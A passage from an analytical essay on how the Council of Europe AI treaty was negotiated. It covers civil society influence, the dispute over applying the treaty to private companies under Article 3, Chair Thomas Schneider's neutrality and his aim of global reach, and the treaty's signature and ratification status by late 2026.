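Hoxtell credits NGOs with more lasting gains, including the duty in Article 16 to assess AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But CAHAI had already recommended such assessments, and Schneider had included them in his first draft. NGOs therefore did not introduce the duty, though they may have helped keep it from being cut.

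The wording on national security is a more persuasive example of civil society influence. According to CAIDP, civil society groups urged states in September 2023 either not to mention national security at all or to treat it only as a ground for lawful, necessary and proportionate restrictions. The groups lost the main argument, because the treaty exempts national security activities, but it does require states to ensure that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. An NGO representative told Hoxtell that this condition was a civil society victory. The United States had also wanted the treaty to cover national security, so it is hard to say how much credit NGOs deserve.

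NGOs had more success with the explanatory report, which does not bind states but can guide judges who interpret the treaty. They asked for it to mention environmental assessments, the EU openly supported them, and the reference was added. A government negotiator told Hoxtell that NGOs' arguments had also influenced states' positions. This may well be true, but nobody outside the Drafting Group could check it.

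Companies lost much less than NGOs by being excluded. The companies realised early that the treaty would probably not impose direct obligations on them, according to Hoxtell, and most limited their contributions. Their attendance at Plenaries fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. NGOs wanted governments to accept stricter rules than many had planned, so they had more to gain from taking part.

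Rotenberg told Swissinfo that closing the Drafting Group had been a "red flag" and "a bad start". By the end, public bodies as well as campaigners were complaining. At the end of the March 2024 Plenary, ENNHRI, whose members are human rights institutions established by law, made a critical statement that the Council of Europe recorded.

Equinet (2024) sent observations on 15 March, the day after the talks ended. It regretted that the treaty lacked "critical elements" already agreed in CAHAI, including clear safeguards on bans and an effective way for people to contest AI systems' decisions. This weakens Schneider's argument that CAHAI's consultations had made up for the closed drafting, because governments had since discarded some of what those consultations produced. But Equinet objected mostly to the treaty's content. It thanked the Drafting Group for considering the safeguards and accepted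 that adding them so late would have been difficult.

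## The dispute over private companies, global reach and the Chair's neutrality

In the closed Drafting Group, governments disagreed most about private companies. They agreed that the treaty would place legal duties only on states, but not on whether a state should have to hold companies to the same rules as its own public bodies. The United States had argued from the start for a treaty covering only the public sector, with support from the UK, Canada and Israel, according to Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023), reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

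### The options for covering companies

At the full meeting that ended on 2 June 2023, the US proposed an "opt-in". The treaty would apply to AI used by public bodies or on their behalf. Beyond that, each state could "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply within its jurisdiction". Euractiv pointed out that treaties usually apply in full unless a state opts out. An opt-in would spare governments the embarrassment of publicly exempting their companies.

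The Council of Europe's draft of December 2023 offered three versions of the article on scope:

- Option A applied the treaty to any use of AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whether by a public body or a company.
- Option B applied it to public authorities and those acting for them. For private companies, states would only have to take "appropriate steps".
- Option C had the same broad scope as Option A, but states would have to address the risks from private companies only "progressively". For public bodies they would have to take all appropriate measures, including legislation.

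The draft does not identify who proposed which option. It also leaves out the American opt-in clause and an "opt-out" that, according to the Council of Europe's meeting report, delegations had discussed earlier that month.

By early 2024 the argument had narrowed to those two ideas. Under the opt-out, as Swissinfo described it, the treaty would cover the public and private sectors, but a state could exempt private companies for a few years before a review. The EU supported this version, which was already a concession, since the Commission had set out to cover both sectors by default, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024).

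The US still wanted an opt-in, under which governments would only "seek to ensure" that adequate measures were in place for companies. Canada, Japan and the UK agreed. They argued that conventions of this kind traditionally protect people against the state, not against other private parties. The Swiss delegation also favoured the opt-in, so Schneider's own government was on the US side of the main dispute.

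The law firm Akin Gump reported in *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) that the January meeting had ended in stalemate. The US, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK had threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. Of the five, only the UK could vote in the committee. The others could still press their case because the treaty would have much less reach without their signatures, as the digital governance project CADE noted in *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*.

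### The letters from industry and civil society

During the January meeting, the Chamber of Progress, the Developers Alliance and the Software & Information Industry Association, three American industry groups, urged US Secretary of State Antony Blinken to reject binding standards for private companies. In SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), they argued that the US would be handing its regulatory authority to "an unelected European body" while Congress was still debating its own rules. They warned of conflict with the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House. They also accused the EU of singling out American firms under its Digital Markets Act, since five of the six companies it had designated as "gatekeepers" were American and none was European.

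The letter overstates the threat, because the treaty would bind the United States only if it chose to ratify. The complaint about the Digital Markets Act concerns a law of the European Union, which is a different organisation from the Council of Europe. The groups had a stronger point about timing, because a detailed treaty could have committed the United States on questions that Congress had not yet settled.

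Swissinfo suggested that the American position was a response to industry pressure. The letter cannot have prompted that position, because the US had proposed the opt-in almost eight months earlier, but companies may well have lobbied before then.

On 5 March, six days before the final meeting, about 90 organisations and 28 individuals, including Reporters Without Borders and the European Broadcasting Union, published their own letter. They asked governments in AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. This went further than the opt-out, which would have let a government exempt its companies for a time. Marc Rotenberg of CAIDP, who signed the letter, told Swissinfo that the traditional view of human rights treaties was outdated because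 "private companies pose the greatest threat" where AI is concerned.

Public bodies shared some of these concerns. According to CAIDP, the European Data Protection Supervisor criticised the draft's scope, its lack of clarity and the absence of bans. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, in its opinion on the finished text, said it had always wanted such a treaty to include private actors.

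### What Article 3 requires

The European Commission and the US delegation did most of the bargaining over scope, according to CADE's *Landmark agreement reached on Council of Europe's AI treaty*. Under their compromise in Article 3, a state that joins must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures".

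According to the Dutch government's database entry for the Council of Europe treaty, Norway declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, while Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. If both countries have ratified the treaty and it is in force, a private company that uses the same AI tool to screen job applicants in both would be covered by those chapters in Norway and by the other measures in Ukraine.

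Norway would need laws or other measures to carry out the treaty's specific obligations for this tool, covering transparency, discrimination and risk assessment. An applicant whose human rights the tool had violated would need access to a remedy. Norway could decide how to meet these requirements, and its existing law might already meet many of them.

Ukraine would still have to address the tool's risks, including discrimination against applicants. It could do so through its employment law, for example, either alone or with guidance for employers. It would not have to apply each of the safeguards in Chapters II to VI to the company. If a ministry used the tool, or paid the company to screen applicants on its behalf, Ukraine would have the same obligations as Norway.

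An applicant could not sue the company in either country under the treaty alone, because its provisions do not apply directly. The Swiss government confirmed this to its parliament in May 2025, according to datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)*.

The compromise gave each side part of what it wanted. Under the American opt-in, a state could have joined without any firm duty concerning private companies. Article 3 creates that duty and requires each state to declare publicly how it will meet it. The EU's opt-out would have made exemptions temporary, whereas a state can use "other appropriate measures" indefinitely. Wolfgang Benedek of the University of Graz later asked what a binding treaty added if states could leave companies to regulate themselves. The wording does not make clear how far a state could rely on self-regulation.

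### Schneider's case for a global treaty

At a June 2024 session of EuroDIG, an annual European forum on internet governance, Schneider said there had been "hard fights" over whether to write a European convention, built on the European Convention on Human Rights and its court, or one that could attract other countries. He favoured the second because companies outside Europe develop most AI systems. These remarks come from the automatically generated transcript in EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024).

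He had made a similar argument to the Italian news agency ANSA (2024) that February, calling the treaty "a bridge for global cooperation" among democracies. Countries had different traditions of regulating the private sector, he said, and negotiators were discussing how much to require and how much to leave to each state. He told Swissinfo that Europe would remain a "closed club" without the countries with the largest AI industries, and that other countries would not sign a text that considered only European interests.

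The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* gives this reasoning some general support, describing a pattern in which fewer states ratify the more rigid human rights treaties. But a treaty that many states accept because it requires little of them may change little, so the number of signatures alone does not show that the trade-off was worthwhile.

Schneider also said that a global approach was part of his mandate. Swissinfo objected that the terms of reference asked for "a global view of the subject" and consultation with international partners, not for as many signatories as possible. Swissinfo described the terms correctly, but in their June 2022 instruction the ministers' deputies had also asked for a treaty open to non-members.

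Schneider therefore had to take non-members into account. But the same instruction required the committee to base the treaty on the Council of Europe's standards, and it left the negotiators to decide how much to concede for an American or Japanese signature.

### Whether the Chair was neutral

Some participants thought Schneider had taken sides. Euractiv's unnamed sources, quoted by Swissinfo, said that he and the Secretariat "were not neutral throughout the negotiations". The sources said both had promoted the arguments of the US and other observer states and put aside opposing ones.

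Euractiv's June 2023 article had criticised only the Secretariat, reporting that it had gone along with the opt-in idea to keep participation broad. One anonymous source thought the Secretariat might also be hoping for American money to promote the treaty, as the US already paid for such work on the cybercrime convention. Euractiv later suggested that Switzerland also had a motive, since Alain Berset, a former Swiss minister, was a candidate for Secretary General of the Council of Europe. Schneider dismissed this, saying he had spoken to Berset two or three times in 13 years and that Berset "probably wouldn't even recognise me".

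Schneider's main answer was that "all sides accuse me of not giving their position enough attention". He described himself as a moderator and service provider who was not allowed to express an opinion. He said that, when in doubt, he would rather include a proposal in the text, even if he was sure it could not win a majority.

The published record partly supports him. His first draft covered companies, against American wishes, and the draft of December 2023 still included an option that did not distinguish between the public and private sectors. The Commission and the US negotiated the final compromise largely between themselves. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, welcomed the outcome as "an effective legal framework at the global level" in *Text of first legally binding global instrument to address risks* (2024), but the EU had just agreed to the text and was unlikely to criticise it.

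But Schneider was not neutral about the treaty's purpose. At EuroDIG he said that he "was convinced, and so was the Secretariat," that global reach was important, and that the media had criticised him for being too inviting to non-Europeans. This preference was bound to affect how he weighed the competing demands. If the treaty needed American and Japanese signatures to succeed, objections from those countries could block a proposal in a way that an NGO's could not. His successive drafts had also become more general.

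None of this proves that he suppressed European arguments. Proving that would require knowing what happened in the Drafting Group, and the public reports do not attribute positions to governments. Complaints from every side are a weak defence, because a chair can favour one side and still disappoint it. The complaints that Swissinfo and Euractiv reported came from people who wanted a stricter treaty. The evidence better supports the charge that he favoured a global treaty, with the concessions this required, than the charge that he handled proposals unfairly.

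### The Spanish and Canadian negotiators' accounts

Schneider moderated the EuroDIG session himself, with the heads of the Spanish and Canadian delegations on the panel. Mario Hernández Ramos, the Spaniard who succeeded him as chair three months later, said Schneider had done "a very terrific job". Both panellists were friendly and largely satisfied with the treaty, so they were unlikely to be its harshest critics. However, they disagreed openly about how it relates to the EU AI Act.

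Hernández Ramos said there would have been no convention without the AI Act. Spain had wanted more ambitious protection, including specific rights concerning AI. Some governments would not accept detailed international rules before they had national ones, so they would agree only to general principles. EU countries could accept this because the AI Act would govern companies in their own markets. He thought a general commitment from Canada, the US and Israel on the private sector was better than nothing.

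David Fairchild, who led the Canadian delegation, was asked to respond and answered "No". He had often argued in the negotiating room that Canada was there to sign an international treaty and was not interested in a body of European law, an argument that "didn't necessarily please the European Commission". He saw his job as keeping the text usable for as many states as possible. Most countries had no AI legislation to build on, so negotiators had to concentrate on what everyone could accept.

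Fairchild and Hernández Ramos were partly answering different questions. Fairchild was right that a Council of Europe treaty does not legally depend on an EU regulation, and most of the non-EU states had nothing like the AI Act. Hernández Ramos was explaining what made a loose treaty acceptable to the EU, and the timetable supports his explanation. Euractiv reported in June 2023 that the Commission had secured more time in the negotiations, which by then were moving at the same pace as the AI Act. If the EU had not been about to adopt its own rules, it would have had much more reason to insist on a strict Article 3.

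The panelists also disagreed about innovation. Hernández Ramos said there was no real conflict between innovation and human rights, since developers should respect rights from the outset. Schneider, speaking as an economist, replied that companies in a competitive market have an incentive to go to the limits of what the law allows. His point is also an argument for stating those limits precisely, which is awkward for a defender of flexible rules.

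Fairchild defended the compromise as half a loaf, which was better than none, and said that later protocols could improve it. He compared a framework treaty to a rule that everyone must have a cat that catches mice, whatever its colour. Schneider similarly concluded that the treaty contained some obligations on the "what", with considerable choice in the "how", "but the what is clear". His summary fits the public sector better than the private one, because a state that chooses "other appropriate measures" for companies can decide, to some extent, which protections to give a job applicant as well as how to provide them.

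At a 2024 event of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, he gave another reason for flexible rules. According to ITU's *AI Governance Day*, he compared AI to engines. He said that governments regulate the people who drive them, the infrastructure and the protection of those affected, and that what matters is "the function of the engine". The comparison explains why he did not want a single set of rules for all AI. But governments also set safety and emission standards for engines themselves, so the comparison is not an argument against rules for the technology.

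### Signatures and ratifications by late 2026

In October 2026 the Dutch database entry for the Council of Europe treaty listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The treaty takes effect just over three months after five parties, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needed at least four more ratifications, including three by member states. It therefore cannot be in force in December 2026, more than two years after it opened for signature.

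Of the 11 non-member states that took part in the negotiations, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay have signed. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. Every signatory from outside Europe took part in the negotiations. Of the Council of Europe's 19 members outside the EU, 15 have signed.

None of the 27 EU states has signed the treaty separately. The EU's ratification covers matters within its own competence. In its proposal to conclude the treaty, the European Commission said the AI Act fully harmonises the rules on marketing and using AI systems across the member states.

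Only three signatories, Norway, Ukraine and the EU, have made declarations on private companies. The EU declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI by implementing the AI Act, and that other EU law may contribute. The treaty will therefore probably add few duties for companies in the EU. The US, the UK, Canada, Japan and Switzerland have not yet declared which route they will take, but they can still do so when they ratify.

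The American signature was Schneider's greatest success in attracting countries outside Europe, but it may not lead to ratification. The Biden administration signed on the day the convention opened for signature and left office four months later. Swissinfo reported in 2024 that ratification would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which US lawmakers widely considered unlikely. Schneider had said earlier that he did not know whether the US would sign, but he thought its participation in the negotiations mattered to other countries.

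Switzerland signed the convention in March 2025 and intends to ratify it. According to datenrecht.ch, its government planned to publish a draft law for consultation by the end of 2026, with rules aimed mainly at public bodies but also covering companies where fundamental rights might be at stake. The government defended the wording of Article 3 as a way to let more countries join, and said differences between legal systems mattered for Switzerland too.

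So far, the policy has brought in important signatures but no binding commitment from a non-European state. The concession on companies is already part of the treaty, whatever those states do next. Several of them might have stayed out of a stricter treaty, as they had threatened, but it could have bound the EU and other willing countries to more. Hoxtell concluded in 2025 that the private-sector and national security exemptions would probably limit the treaty's effectiveness. Article 3 requires every party to do something about private companies, so "exemption" is slightly too strong, but the minimum is hard to identify until more states ratify and explain their measures.

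Schneider has continued to work on AI governance across regions. In February 2026 he told an AI summit in New Delhi that Switzerland was proud to host the next one, in Geneva in 2027 (Schneider, *From New Delhi to Geneva*, 2026). In a keynote there, he compared AI's potential to transform society to that of the printing press and said that its development must benefit everyone, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026).

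The Council of Europe's *Ambassador Thomas Schneider highlights practical implementation of AI governance* (2026) identifies Schneider as vice-chair of its Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies, which had recently admitted Egypt as an observer. He is no longer vice-chair of the CAI.
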